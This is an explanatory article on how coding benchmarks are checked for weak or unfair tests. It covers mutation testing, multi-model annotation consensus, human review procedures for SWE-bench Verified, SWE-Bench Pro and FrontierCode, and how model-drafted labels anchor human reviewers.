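Coverage alone would not have caught the problem with the piano. Clicking a key runs the code that plays the sound, so those lines count as covered even though no test checks the result. Yang and colleagues added three checks for this kind of fault:

- A linter, a program that examines code without running it, looks for 21 patterns that suggest a weak test. Examples include a test that checks only that the program did not crash, one that accepts either of two answers, and one that contains only "pass". The agent has to revise whatever the linter flags.
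- Each test must pass on the original program every time it runs.
- Each test must fail on a dummy, a trivially wrong program.

Without the quality checks, an average of 18.5% of a task's tests passed on a dummy. With the linter and feedback from test runs, this fell to 3.7%, and Yang and colleagues deleted the tests that still passed. Four leading models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests but stayed in the same order, so weak tests can greatly inflate scores without changing the ranking.

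These checks might still have missed the silent piano. Its test fails on a blank page, the obvious dummy for a web application. The linter's rule applies to tests that consist entirely of "pass", but the piano's empty step is in a longer test with two real checks. A similar rule would have to check each Then step separately.

Repeated runs on the original also have limits. One published example tests zstd, a compression tool. The test compresses random data, damages the file by setting one byte to a fixed value, and expects zstd to detect the damage. About once in 256 runs, the byte will already have that value, so the file is undamaged and a correct program fails the test. A few trial runs would rarely reveal this.

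### Are the generated tests fair?

An agent that reads the source code can write tests for features that the documentation never mentions. Yang and colleagues argue that such tests are fair in principle because the tested model can run the original program and see how it responds to any input. They also audited all 200 tasks and report that no test uses an undocumented command.

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a blog post about the benchmark, disputes this. It identifies two commands in seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences, that the tests use but the documentation given to the model omits. A model could in theory discover one of them, kfreq, by trying words at random, but nobody would work that way. Yang and colleagues count a task as solved only if every test passes, so a single undocumented command can prevent a model from solving it. Overly strict tests in SWE-bench have the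 same fault, even though ProgramBench's tests never look at the code.

A reader commented under the post that in one task, the scoring software ignores 79 tests, about 10% of the total, because the original program fails them. The check on the original program is meant to discard such tests, so they don't affect anyone's score. But they show that the agent misjudged the program's behaviour in about one test out of ten, even though it could read the source code and run the program.

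Yang and colleagues tested nine models, and none solved any task. A week after the release, GPT 5.5 solved one, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview with the benchmark's lead author. It is therefore possible to pass all the tests for at least that task.

### Mutation testing

A dummy solution is easy to reject because almost everything about it is wrong. Real attempts by models tend to be mostly right, so a useful test has to detect small faults, which makes it harder to write. Salesforce had 12 models write tests for faulty programs. On average, 86.4% of the inputs they chose were valid, but only 61.3% triggered the fault.

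Mutation testing measures whether a set of tests can detect small faults. As *Test vs Mutant* (2026) explains, the method puts artificial faults into a working program and runs the tests on each faulty version, known as a mutant. If any test fails, the tests have detected that mutant. If they all pass, the mutant has survived and reveals something that the tests don't check. The result is a score:

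mutation score = mutants detected / valid, distinct mutants

Suppose a builder generates 20 mutants of the piano program. Two don't run and one duplicates another, which leaves 17. If the tests detect 12 of these, the score is 12/17, or about 71%. One of the five survivors might be missing the code that plays the sound, which would show the builder that the test step for sound is empty.

Some mutants survive because the change to the code has no effect on what the program does, so no test could detect it. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that no method can identify all of these equivalent mutants. It leaves them in the calculation because there are usually few in practice. If one of the five surviving mutants were equivalent, the true score would be 12/16, or 75%.

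Older tools create mutants using fixed rules, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. Language models can introduce mistakes that look more like a programmer's. *Test vs Mutant* cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-4's mutants improved the detection of real faults by nearly 30% over the best rule-based tool.

A model can also search for gaps in the tests on purpose. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a model receives a programming problem, a correct solution and the existing tests, and must write a subtly wrong program that passes them all. A much larger set of tests from the EvalPlus collection then shows whether the program is wrong. E2EDev has no larger set, so a person would have to confirm that each surviving mutant is wrong, which would take a few seconds for one like the silent piano.

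The computing time would be manageable. Running all of E2EDev's tests on 20 mutants of every project would require about 14,000 test runs. At ten seconds each, they would take about 39 hours on one machine.

Builders can also use mutants while writing the tests. MUTGEN, a tool presented in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025), feeds mutation testing results back to the model so it can improve the tests. E2EDev's repair loop gives the model feedback only when a test rejects the correct program, so adding mutants would extend that feedback to tests that accept a wrong one.

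N-Prog, an older system described in *Combining Bug Detection and Test Case Generation* (2016), combines this idea with human review. It makes small random changes to a program and keeps the versions that still pass the existing tests. It then searches for an input on which the original and a changed version give different outputs, and shows the original's output to a developer. If the output is right, the input and output become a new test. If it is wrong, the developer has found a bug in the original program. Every new test can therefore detect at least one faulty program, and the developer never reviews a test that can't fail. Asking a person whether the original program's behaviour is correct would also help with requirements drafted from code.

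### Consensus among several models

People read every requirement and scenario in E2EDev, which would be expensive for a much larger benchmark. Some builders instead have several models annotate each item, and a person reviews it only if the models disagree.

*A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested annotation by consensus among several models on 2,770 code samples in 277 programming languages. Two models classified each sample separately, and a third joined if they disagreed. People then reviewed the samples on which the models remained divided or were not confident enough, and could see each model's answer and reasoning. Three experienced developers had already labelled all the samples, so Yuan and colleagues could check the results against those labels.

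| Task | Best single model | Where the models agreed | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this JavaScript? | 98.6% correct | 99.1% correct | 0% |
| Is this for web development? | 92.9% | 95.2% | 7% |
| Which of five categories does it belong to? | 85.7% | 91.5% | 33% |
| What new category would fit it? | 45.2% | 83.6% | 67% |

Agreement between models is a useful sign that an answer is right, but it is less reliable on harder tasks. In the five-category task, the models agreed on two thirds of the samples and were wrong on 8.5% of those. Nearly 6% of all samples therefore had a wrong label that reviewers would see only in occasional spot checks.

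Yuan and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 85.5% on the hardest task, but their figures for the automatic and human-reviewed parts would combine to about 92%, so the results for this task need some caution. They also claim to have cut annotation time by 32% to 100%. These percentages are the share of samples that people did not review, and they don't reflect how long the difficult samples took.

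*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a study of historical documents, uses stricter rules. Two models have to agree exactly, and a person decides if they don't. A second pair of models and another person repeat the process independently, and the two results are compared. This can catch mistakes by the human annotators as well as by the models, but not an error that all the models share. It also requires people to review more items.

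Consensus is also easier to apply to labels than to tests. Two people or models can write different scripts that check the same thing, so comparing the text reveals little about whether they agree. Yuan and colleagues had a mild version of this problem when they let models invent categories, and the models put similar samples under "hardware description" and "HDL programming". A more practical way to compare tests is to run each model's scripts on the same set of correct and faulty programs and have a person review the cases where the verdicts differ.

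## What human reviewers check and correct

Several models can agree on a wrong label, so most benchmark builders still have people review at least some of the items. Benchmarks differ in what reviewers may do with a faulty item. SWE-bench Verified reviewers could only keep or reject a task. E2EDev reviewers edited requirements and tests until they agreed on them. SWE-Bench Pro reviewers rewrote the task descriptions to cover what the tests check.

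### Filtering: SWE-bench Verified

For OpenAI, 93 software developers with Python experience reviewed 1,699 tasks, chosen at random from the 2,294 in the original SWE-bench. OpenAI's engineers had first labelled 50 tasks, and every applicant had to pass a test based on these. The reviewers did not need to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to study the code.

In OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, the company told reviewers to imagine an experienced engineer who can see the code and the issue text but can't ask anyone for clarification. They then scored the task on two questions:

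| Score | Is the issue clear enough? | Do the tests accept all reasonable solutions? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes, it is clear what a solution must do | Yes |
| 1 | It has gaps, but also a sensible interpretation | They accept most, but may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | It is vague, and a successful solution could mean several things | They may reject some perfectly reasonable ones |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | They are too narrow or too broad, or check something else |

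OpenAI treated scores of 0 and 1 as minor and scores of 2 and 3 as severe. Reviewers had to justify both scores in writing. They also estimated how long the fix would take and could report any other major problem.

When judging the issue, reviewers were not supposed to follow links or read the discussion below it, because the model receives neither. However, the instructions told them to open the developers' pull request before they started. Someone who has just seen the fix may find a vague issue clearer than it is. Builders could avoid this by showing reviewers the solution only after they have scored the issue.

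### The scikit-learn task

The instructions use the earlier scikit-learn task about the ignored "copy" setting as an example of both a vague issue (score 2) and unsuitable tests (score 3).

A developer could reasonably make the setting work, remove it, or explain why it has no effect. To pass the hidden test, a model would have to guess that the project wanted to keep the setting for now and add a warning. It would also have to guess the warning's wording, including the version that deprecated the setting (0.22) and the one that would end support for it (0.24).

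Either score would have been enough to remove this task. A reviewer couldn't repair it by adding the warning to the issue text, although that would have taken only a sentence.

### One objection is enough

Three developers scored each task separately, and OpenAI used the highest score on each question, so a single severe score was enough to remove a task.

At least one reviewer flagged 38.3% of tasks for an underspecified prompt and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. At least 31% of all tasks fall in both groups, which makes sense because a test often seems unfair when the issue doesn't mention what it checks. For these and other problems, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. It then selected the final 500 by including as many as possible of the tasks that would take more than an hour and drawing the rest at random.

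OpenAI acknowledges that this filter was probably overzealous. Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags a sound task 10% of the time. All three will accept it with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so 27.1% of sound tasks are lost. Suppose each reviewer also catches a real flaw 60% of the time. All three will miss it with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so only 6.4% of flawed tasks survive. With the same reviewers, other rules give very different results:

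| A task goes if | Sound tasks lost | Flawed tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three reviewers flags it | 27.1% | 6.4% |
| At least two flag it | 2.8% | 35.2% |
| All three flag it | 0.1% | 78.4% |

OpenAI had more candidates than it needed, so losing some sound tasks was acceptable. The main drawback was the expense. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a study of how to automate this kind of review, cites an estimate of about $100 per task. At that rate, the review would have cost about $170,000, or $340 for each of the 500 tasks in the final set.

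A strict filter also tends to leave small fixes, because a larger change involves more decisions that an issue may not mention. In the same study, gold patches averaged 78 lines for tasks whose tests all three reviewers considered unfair, compared with 14 lines where all three accepted the tests. About 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced developer more than an hour, compared with 9% of SWE-bench Verified.

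GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. OpenAI checked whether this was only because the tasks were easier, and found scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. This suggests the filter removed many impossible tasks. The rise was clearest in the two easiest groups, which contain most of the tasks. But each group covers a wide range of estimated completion times, such as 15 minutes to an hour, so the filter could still have kept a larger share of the simpler tasks within it.

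### When reviewers miss the same flaw

The 6.4% figure assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all reviewers miss the same fifth of the flaws, and that each independently catches 75% of the rest. A single reviewer still catches 60% of flaws, but all three now miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³, or about 21%. More reviewers could not bring that share below 20%.

Review instructions can create such a blind spot. OpenAI asked reviewers in detail whether the tests might reject a correct solution, but did not separately ask whether the tests might accept a wrong one. A reviewer who noticed a low-coverage test could mention it only under "other issues".

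Reviewers can also all miss a problem that their instructions cover. OpenAI had warned its reviewers about tests that depend on an error message the issue doesn't mention. In *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, two researchers reread the roughly 660 tasks whose tests all three reviewers had accepted. They dropped 148 from their own dataset, either because the tests required an exact, unstated error message or because the two researchers couldn't agree. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) later used two models to check the finished benchmark and flagged 23% of its tasks for overly strict tests.

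### How often the three reviewers agreed

OpenAI published every reviewer's labels, so others can check how much the result depends on the any-of-three rule. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* includes counts of the tasks on which all three agreed:

| | Flagged by at least one reviewer | Flagged by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | About 650 tasks (38.3%) | 61 tasks (3.6%) |
| Tests that may reject correct solutions | About 1,040 tasks (61.1%) | 321 tasks (18.9%) |

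The share of tasks counted as underspecified is either 38% or 4%, depending on how many reviewers have to object. Neither figure directly measures how many tasks are flawed.

The counts also limit the possible values of Fleiss' kappa. On the question about tests, reviewers were unanimous on about 981 tasks and split two to one on the other 718. In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs of reviewers agrees, so observed agreement is (981 + 718/3) / 1,699, or about 0.72. Chance agreement depends on how many of the split tasks had one objection and how many had two. Across all possible mixes, kappa is between 0.36 and 0.43 for tests, and between 0.10 and 0.41 for the clarity of the issue. Both ranges are well below 0.61, the threshold for "substantial" agreement.

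Trained developers with detailed instructions often disagreed about whether a task was fair. This is a reason to use several reviewers, but it also means that another group of 93 developers would probably have selected a noticeably different set of 500 tasks.

Other benchmarks that followed OpenAI's approach removed a smaller share of their candidate tasks. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a set of repair tasks from mobile apps, excluded 24.8% of 541, and *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) excluded about a third of 2,456. The projects and review procedures differ, so the lower rates don't show that the original SWE-bench was worse. In Multi-SWE-bench, for example, two people labelled each task and then reviewed each other's work to agree on a single label, so one reviewer could talk the other out of an objection.

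### Revising until people agree

E2EDev's reviewers also had to agree, but they could edit the items. Four annotators corrected each requirement by checking it against the running application, and each scenario by following its steps.

A fifth, more senior expert, the Gold Checker, then reviews their work. The three yes-or-no scoring criteria are equivalence, completeness and correctness. If agreement (Fleiss' kappa) is above 0.7 on all three, the Gold Checker writes the final version or discards the item. Otherwise, the Gold Checker explains what is wrong and the annotators redo the work. When somebody proposes a new scenario, the Gold Checker reviews it and sends it to all four annotators for the same process.

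Liu and colleagues don't specify how many items they combined to calculate each kappa. They must have combined more than one, because if all four annotators give a single item the same score, chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides by zero.

This is a sensible way to improve a benchmark. If one person notices that a scenario leaves out a step, everyone benefits, and the builders can fix the scenario instead of discarding it. But the final kappa is weak evidence of how reliable the reviewers' judgements are. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) explains that agreement measures reliability only if people have the same instructions and work independently of each other.

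After feedback, annotators know what the Gold Checker thinks. They may agree because the explanation convinced them, or because they want to finish and the Gold Checker is senior. Kappa is the same in either case. If the Gold Checker has misunderstood a requirement, detailed feedback will spread the mistake to all four annotators and raise kappa.

Repeating the work until kappa is high enough can also let annotators pass by chance. If their true agreement is below 0.7, but random variation gives each round a 20% chance of measuring above 0.7, they have a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of passing within five rounds even if nobody learns anything.

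The usual solution is to separate independent judging from consensus discussion. Virginia Tech's *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability*, a teaching guide, recommends that teams who work by consensus set aside some fresh items for each member to judge alone before any discussion.

### The blind audit of E2EDev

Liu and colleagues later ran a similar check, adding five outside experts to the original five reviewers and giving all ten a random sample of 100 finished tests. The reviewers judged the tests without seeing each other's verdicts and reached a kappa of 0.81.

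This is better evidence than the 0.79 from the main process, because the reviewers got no feedback and nobody repeated the work to reach a high enough score. But half of the panel had helped produce the tests and had already learned the Gold Checker's standards. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten reviewers, 10 consist of two people from the original team. A separate kappa for the five newcomers would have shown whether people from outside the project agree equally well.

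Reviewers can also agree that a test is bad, so a high kappa doesn't mean that the tests are good. Assuming the panel used the same yes-or-no scores as before, kappa could reach 0.81 only if most reviewers rejected at least one test on some criterion. If they had raised only scattered objections, kappa would have been much lower. The audit therefore seems to have found faults in the finished benchmark, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many there were or whether they corrected them.

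The number of rejected tests would have been more useful than kappa. If reviewers had rejected 4 of the 100, for example, the share of faulty tests in the whole benchmark would probably be between 2% and 10%.

Liu and colleagues don't say whether the reviewers saw the Python scripts as well as the scenarios. If the reviewers saw only the scenarios, all ten could have approved the virtual piano's sound test, because its fault is only in the script.

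### Rewriting the task to match its tests

Rejecting two thirds of the candidates is practical only when there are many. SWE-Bench Pro needs long, complex changes, which are the most likely to have incomplete descriptions, so Deng and colleagues had people add the missing information.

Their starting material was often poor. One change to a contact manager came with the title "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)" and no description. An annotator turned it into a full report, with the steps to reproduce the problem and the expected result. The finished task description has up to three parts:

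- The problem statement describes what is wrong or missing, in the style of a GitHub issue.
- The requirements list the behaviour that the tests check. If a test looks for an exact error message, a requirement includes that message.
- The interface gives the names, locations and inputs of any new functions or classes that the tests use. Tasks that don't need any leave this part out.

Annotators write the requirements by looking at the gold patch and the tests, but they are not allowed to include any code from the solution. In the scikit-learn example, the task would have been fair and usable if a requirement had specified a deprecation warning and its exact wording. However, the model would no longer have had to decide what to do about the setting.

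To measure how much the added text matters, Deng and colleagues ran two models on the 731 public tasks with and without it.

| Model | Full description | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Both models lost about two thirds of their score. Deng and colleagues conclude that, without the extra detail, models write a wider range of valid solutions and the tests reject many of them. This very likely explains part of the drop.

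But the requirements also make the work easier, because they can specify which file to change, which cases to handle and how the parts should fit together. The experiment can't separate this help from the removal of unfair failures. That would require people to read the patches that failed without the requirements and count how many actually solved the problem. Elsewhere in the paper, Deng and colleagues write that a model should be able to solve each task from the problem statement alone, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 8%.

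### Do the requirements give too much away?

One SWE-Bench Pro task requires a change to Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every book. When Amazon has no data on a book, the program should try Google Books. The requirements name the function that must save the data and the file it belongs in. They also cover what to do if Google returns more than one match. The interface lists eight functions, classes and methods.

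Snorkel AI designed *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) around the objection that nobody gives a senior engineer such instructions. Its website shows the Open Library task next to a version written as a workplace chat message. The original has 6,008 characters and mentions about 39 names from the code, while the message has 639 characters and mentions none.

Henry Ehrenberg, who leads the project, gives an example from Harbor, a program for running AI evaluations. A developer extended Harbor to handle tasks with several steps. It recognises these tasks by a folder named "steps", but "phases" would have worked just as well. If the description specifies every choice like this, the model has little left to design. *SpecBench* (2026) similarly criticises benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Pro for assuming a "perfect specification" and so never testing whether a model can help to write one.

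Deng and colleagues reply that tests written in advance reject valid solutions unless the description states the names and behaviour the tests check for. Ehrenberg agrees, but argues that builders should change the tests and leave the request as a person would write it.

In Senior SWE-Bench, an expert writes a general recipe for checking each new feature. Once the tested model has submitted its code, a second model reads the code and turns the recipe into tests that use whatever names the first model chose. Another model reviews the tests, and ordinary software then runs them. Ehrenberg considers three kinds of test fair:

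- Tests of behaviour that the request describes.
- Tests of established practices in the project that affect how the program works, such as using its existing login system.
- Tests of general good practice with no reasonable alternative. A service that could return 20 million results has to limit them, for example, even if nobody asked for that.

This makes evaluation slower and more expensive, and the same code could get a different verdict on another run. Snorkel AI checks that the process repeatedly accepts the reference solution and rejects an empty one. These are the easiest cases, and neither check tests whether the process accepts a good solution that looks nothing like the reference, which is the method's main purpose.

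Snorkel AI's results also suggest that added detail itself makes tasks easier. In July 2026, about half of the tasks had no solution that met the benchmark's standards for both correctness and code quality. When models received a version with more guidance, they solved all but about five of the 100 tasks. Senior SWE-Bench adapts its tests to the submitted code, so mismatched names can't explain much of this difference. They probably don't explain all of the drop that Deng and colleagues measured, either.

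The two benchmarks therefore measure different skills. A SWE-Bench Pro score shows how well a model carries out a detailed specification, and it overstates how well the model would handle a short request. Some of the detail is easier to justify than the rest. A product manager might well decide what happens when Google returns two matches, but the function name stage_from_google_books is specified only because the tests refer to it. Many of these names would be unnecessary if the tests used the program's public interface.

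Rewriting doesn't catch everything either, because an annotator can overlook a detail that a test depends on. Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks as having overly strict tests, even with the requirements and interface included.

### Criteria written by maintainers

A project's maintainers may be the best people to judge a solution, since they decide which changes to merge. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 pull requests written by AI. SWE-bench's tests can catch only changes that don't work or that break something else, while the maintainers could also reject a change because its code was poor.

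*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, in which maintainers set the standard from the start. More than 20 developers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 projects that they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

The maintainer writes a list of criteria for each task and marks a criterion as blocking if they would refuse to merge a change that failed it. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on which weighted criteria it meets, including less serious ones such as readability. Software checks some criteria by running tests, and models judge others. A model can adapt the tests to the names used in a submitted solution, as in Senior SWE-Bench.

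The maintainer then tests the criteria by writing a deliberately wrong or lazy solution to see whether it passes, and a correct solution that differs from the reference to see whether it fails. They also write four solutions of different quality to check that the scores are spread out sensibly. OpenAI's reviewers had to imagine a valid solution that the tests might reject, while FrontierCode's maintainers write one and run it. Running a real solution seems a much more reliable way to find overly strict tests. The wrong solution also helps to find low-coverage tests, which OpenAI hardly asked about.

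A maintainer's standards can be stricter than the request. One task asks for a function called LOG_WARNING and tells the model to use it for every warning in the program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the same output. The user would see the same text, but the solution failed a blocking criterion. The maintainer has a good reason for the criterion, since the lines would be separated if someone later changed where the function sends its output. Still, a reviewer following OpenAI's instructions might have flagged it for rejecting a reasonable solution.

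The criterion is too strict if the score is meant to measure whether the program works, but fair if it is meant to measure whether this project would accept the change, since the maintainer decides that. Another maintainer of the same project might not have blocked the change, though, and Lu and colleagues don't report how often two maintainers would choose the same blocking criteria.

Cognition reports that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro. In one place this figure refers to wrong solutions that pass, and in another to all misclassified solutions, which would also include correct ones that fail. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't check which definition is right.

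The company released a new version in October 2026, with 43% more blocking criteria. Some of these cover things the request leaves out but a careful developer would notice, such as the same bug in a second place. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, scored 45.5%.

According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), 80% of tasks have a reference solution that differs from the change the project originally merged, up from 60% in the first version. The company explains that its reviewers often found unusual cases that the merged code didn't handle properly. In one project, an automated check found a security hole. By contrast, OpenAI had told reviewers in its instructions that the merged change solved the issue, so checking that change was not part of their job.

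## When a model's draft sways or replaces the reviewer

Benchmark builders have tried to reduce the amount of expert review by having a model judge the items instead of a person, or by having it draft a judgement for a person to check. Replacing the reviewer works only if the model's labels are about as good as a reviewer's, and using drafts works only if reviewers still notice the errors in them.

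### Labelling tasks with SPICE

Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, automated answering the two questions that OpenAI's reviewers had answered for SWE-bench Verified. They first tried to do this by hand. Seven software engineering researchers spent seven weeks and about 882 hours labelling 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, with two people per task. Their weekly agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is closely related to Fleiss' kappa, ranged from just below zero to 0.46. For OpenAI's reviewers, the team calculated 0.41 on the tests and either 0.21 or 0.24 on the clarity of the issue (the paper gives both figures).

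SPICE handles the two questions separately:

- Issue clarity: a model reads the issue and gives a label with its reasons. The team based the instructions on problems that OpenAI's reviewers had often mentioned, such as missing context.
- Test quality: the model also needs to see the code. Aider, a programming assistant, supplies a condensed map of the repository and the files that the gold patch and the tests change.

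SPICE puts each question to a model three times and takes the majority answer. On 110 tasks, the team compared these labels with the majority view of OpenAI's three reviewers. The best model for each question matched the reviewers' majority 87.3% of the time on issue clarity and 68.5% on tests.

The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because SPICE doesn't seem to do much better on either question than a program that called every issue clear and every test fair. Together with the counts of unanimous verdicts in OpenAI's data, the agreement figures imply that two or more reviewers objected to the issue in about 13% of tasks and to the tests in just under 40%. Such a program would therefore match the majority about 87% of the time on issues and 62% on tests. The 110 tasks may have a different mix of verdicts, because the team took up to ten from each project.

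The team also checked 48 tasks by hand. People agreed with SPICE's label on 93.5% of the issues but only 60% of the tests, which SPICE tended to judge too harshly. They saw its label and explanation before they answered, so the draft may have influenced them. Consistency between runs could help builders decide which test labels to trust. SPICE's three runs gave fairly consistent reasons (0.45) for the test labels people accepted, but agreed no better than chance on the ones they rejected.

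Oliva and colleagues estimate that labelling 1,000 tasks costs $5.10 with SPICE and about $100,000 with people. For the human figure, they assume four engineers each spend 20 minutes on every task at $75 an hour. The SPICE figure is less certain, because the paper elsewhere gives $0.51 per task, or $510 per 1,000. The cost table also uses about 9,500 input tokens (short pieces of text) per task, although a typical test label needed 75,000. Even at $510, SPICE would be about 200 times cheaper than people, so its accuracy matters much more than its exact price. The team has used it to label 6,802 tasks, but recommends that people review the test labels.

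### Replacing one of several raters

A model could also take the place of just one reviewer. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, tried this on ten annotation tasks from earlier research. They gave six models the instructions that the human raters had received, along with a few examples, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. These are the averages for five of the tasks, using the three strongest models:

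| Task | Two people | A person and a model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this summary of a function accurate? | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Does a variable's name fit its value? | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Does this sentence describe a cause and its effect? | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Did a code change deal with an automatic warning? | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

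On seven of the ten tasks, GPT-4 could replace one rater on every item without significantly changing the agreement between raters. With three raters per item, this saves a third of the human work. Most of these tasks require reading only a function or two. The task about warnings had the longest prompts, which included code changes and a lot of background information. The models did badly on it, even though people agreed easily. Length can't be the only difficulty, since the models also struggled with single sentences about cause and effect.

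Unchanged agreement is a lenient standard. Eleven raters judged the variable names, so replacing one could hardly affect the average. On the summaries, people agreed so little that a model could match them without being especially accurate.

As a rule of thumb, Ahmed and colleagues suggest running several models first and letting one replace a rater if the models' agreement with each other is above 0.5. Otherwise, they suggest using a model only for the items on which it is most confident. The rule is based on only ten tasks, so it may not apply to others.

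Judging whether a benchmark's tests are fair is most like the task about warnings, because the reviewer must understand an issue, a patch, the tests and the surrounding code. But the six models date from 2024 or earlier and answered from a single prompt. A current agent can open the relevant files and run the tests, so it would probably do much better than 0.15.

### Newer evidence from ANT-A

*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models with professional annotators. Its collection, ANT-A, has seven datasets of 1,500 items, with detailed guidelines and five independent human labels per item. The items are medical, shopping and general texts and images, with no code.

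They also built a multi-agent annotator called ANT-OR. Three agents label each item and explain their choices, and a fourth compares the explanations and decides. The system first labels 200 items that people have already labelled. When it gets one wrong, a model compares that item with two similar ones the system got right and writes a rule for telling them apart. Later prompts include these rules.

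| | Average accuracy | Medical privacy | Image categories | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, simple prompt | 59.9% | 91.8% | 40.2% | 16.1% |
| ANT-OR | 74.7% | 93.5% | 60.8% | 35.9% |
| People | 88.9% | 93.9% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

ANT-OR nearly matches people at judging whether a text raises privacy concerns, a yes-or-no question, but is far behind them at sorting images into 24 categories or picking out medical terms.

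Ke and colleagues also report that ANT-OR comes within two points of people on Fleiss' kappa, with averages of 61.6 and 63.6 on a scale of 100. This understates the gap. To calculate the first figure, they added ANT-OR to the five people as a sixth rater, so 10 of the 15 possible pairs still consist of two people. If the average over all pairs falls by two points, the five pairs that include ANT-OR must be about six points lower. (One of the seven scores in each average is also a different measure, because kappa doesn't suit the medical terms.)

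The accuracy figures have the opposite bias. ANT-OR's label counts as correct if it agrees with at least two of the five people, but a person's label has to agree with only one of the other four. The real gap is therefore probably larger than the kappas suggest and smaller than the accuracies suggest.

ANT-OR runs on open models from 2025, which are weaker than the best current ones. A more relevant test would compare current agents with human auditors on the same coding tasks, as OpenAI did in 2026.

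### How a draft changes the labels

A model that isn't reliable enough to replace a reviewer can still write a first draft, but the reviewer may then anchor on it, which means staying close to the first answer they see. Linguists faced this problem long before language models, because they often use software to label the grammar of large text collections and then have people correct the labels.

The Penn Treebank project, which built a well-known collection of English text, tested this method in 1993. People who corrected a program's labels worked faster than people who started from scratch, and they agreed with each other on 96.5% of words, compared with 92.8%. Many later projects copied the method. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested whether it produces better labels.

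They used 360 sentences and five students with months of annotation experience. One student labelled each sentence from scratch and a second reviewed the result. Two others reviewed drafts by Turbo and RBG, two programs that work out how the words in a sentence depend on each other. The reviewers didn't know who or what had written a draft, and they had to approve or correct every word. This produced three answer keys, which the team used to score both programs:

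| Answer key based on | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's draft | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's draft | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's draft | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two programs tie on the key that people wrote. On each of the other two keys, the program that wrote the draft scores about four points higher than the other program. Each program also scores higher on the key drafted by the other program than on the human one, which suggests that reviewers accepted labels that both programs tend to produce but people would not have chosen.

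Higher scores alone don't show that the labels are worse, since a good draft might correct human mistakes. The fifth student therefore compared the keys wherever they differed, without knowing which was which, and preferred the human version 57% to 64% of the time.

### Suggestions from language models

Suggestions from language models can have a larger effect. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 online workers to label the themes in quotes from community conversations. Five people labelled each quote, some with suggestions from a model and some without. In the main dataset, only 40% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by a majority of people working without suggestions. With suggestions, the share was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them.

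Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of human labels to grade the same GPT-4 answers. GPT-4's F1 score, which counts both wrong and missing labels, was 0.47 against the labels from people working alone and 0.79 against those from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose by a similar amount when the labels came from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

The suggestions also made people agree more with each other. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. E2EDev's reviewers judged shared drafts too, which may have raised their kappa in the same way.

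The suggestions didn't save time either. People took 54 seconds per item without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although some of the extra time went on rating the suggestions. They felt more confident with the suggestions. The themes are a matter of interpretation and the workers were not specialists, so experts who check a program's behaviour may be harder to influence.

Model suggestions can sway experts too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy specialists to assign topics to interview transcripts, each working on one transcript with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. The specialists chose 71% of the model's labels when they could see them and 44% when they couldn't. In this case the suggestions saved a lot of time, raising the specialists' speed from 96 to 225 words a minute.

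In an earlier stage, the specialists had worked in pairs to list the topics. The pair who started with GPT-4's list mostly merged or deleted its entries and finished with 12 topics, while the pair who started from nothing finished with 27. The final list of 20, which all four agreed on, included five topics that GPT-4 had missed. With only two people in each group, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that someone reviewing a draft of test scenarios may correct every scenario in it and never think of the missing ones.

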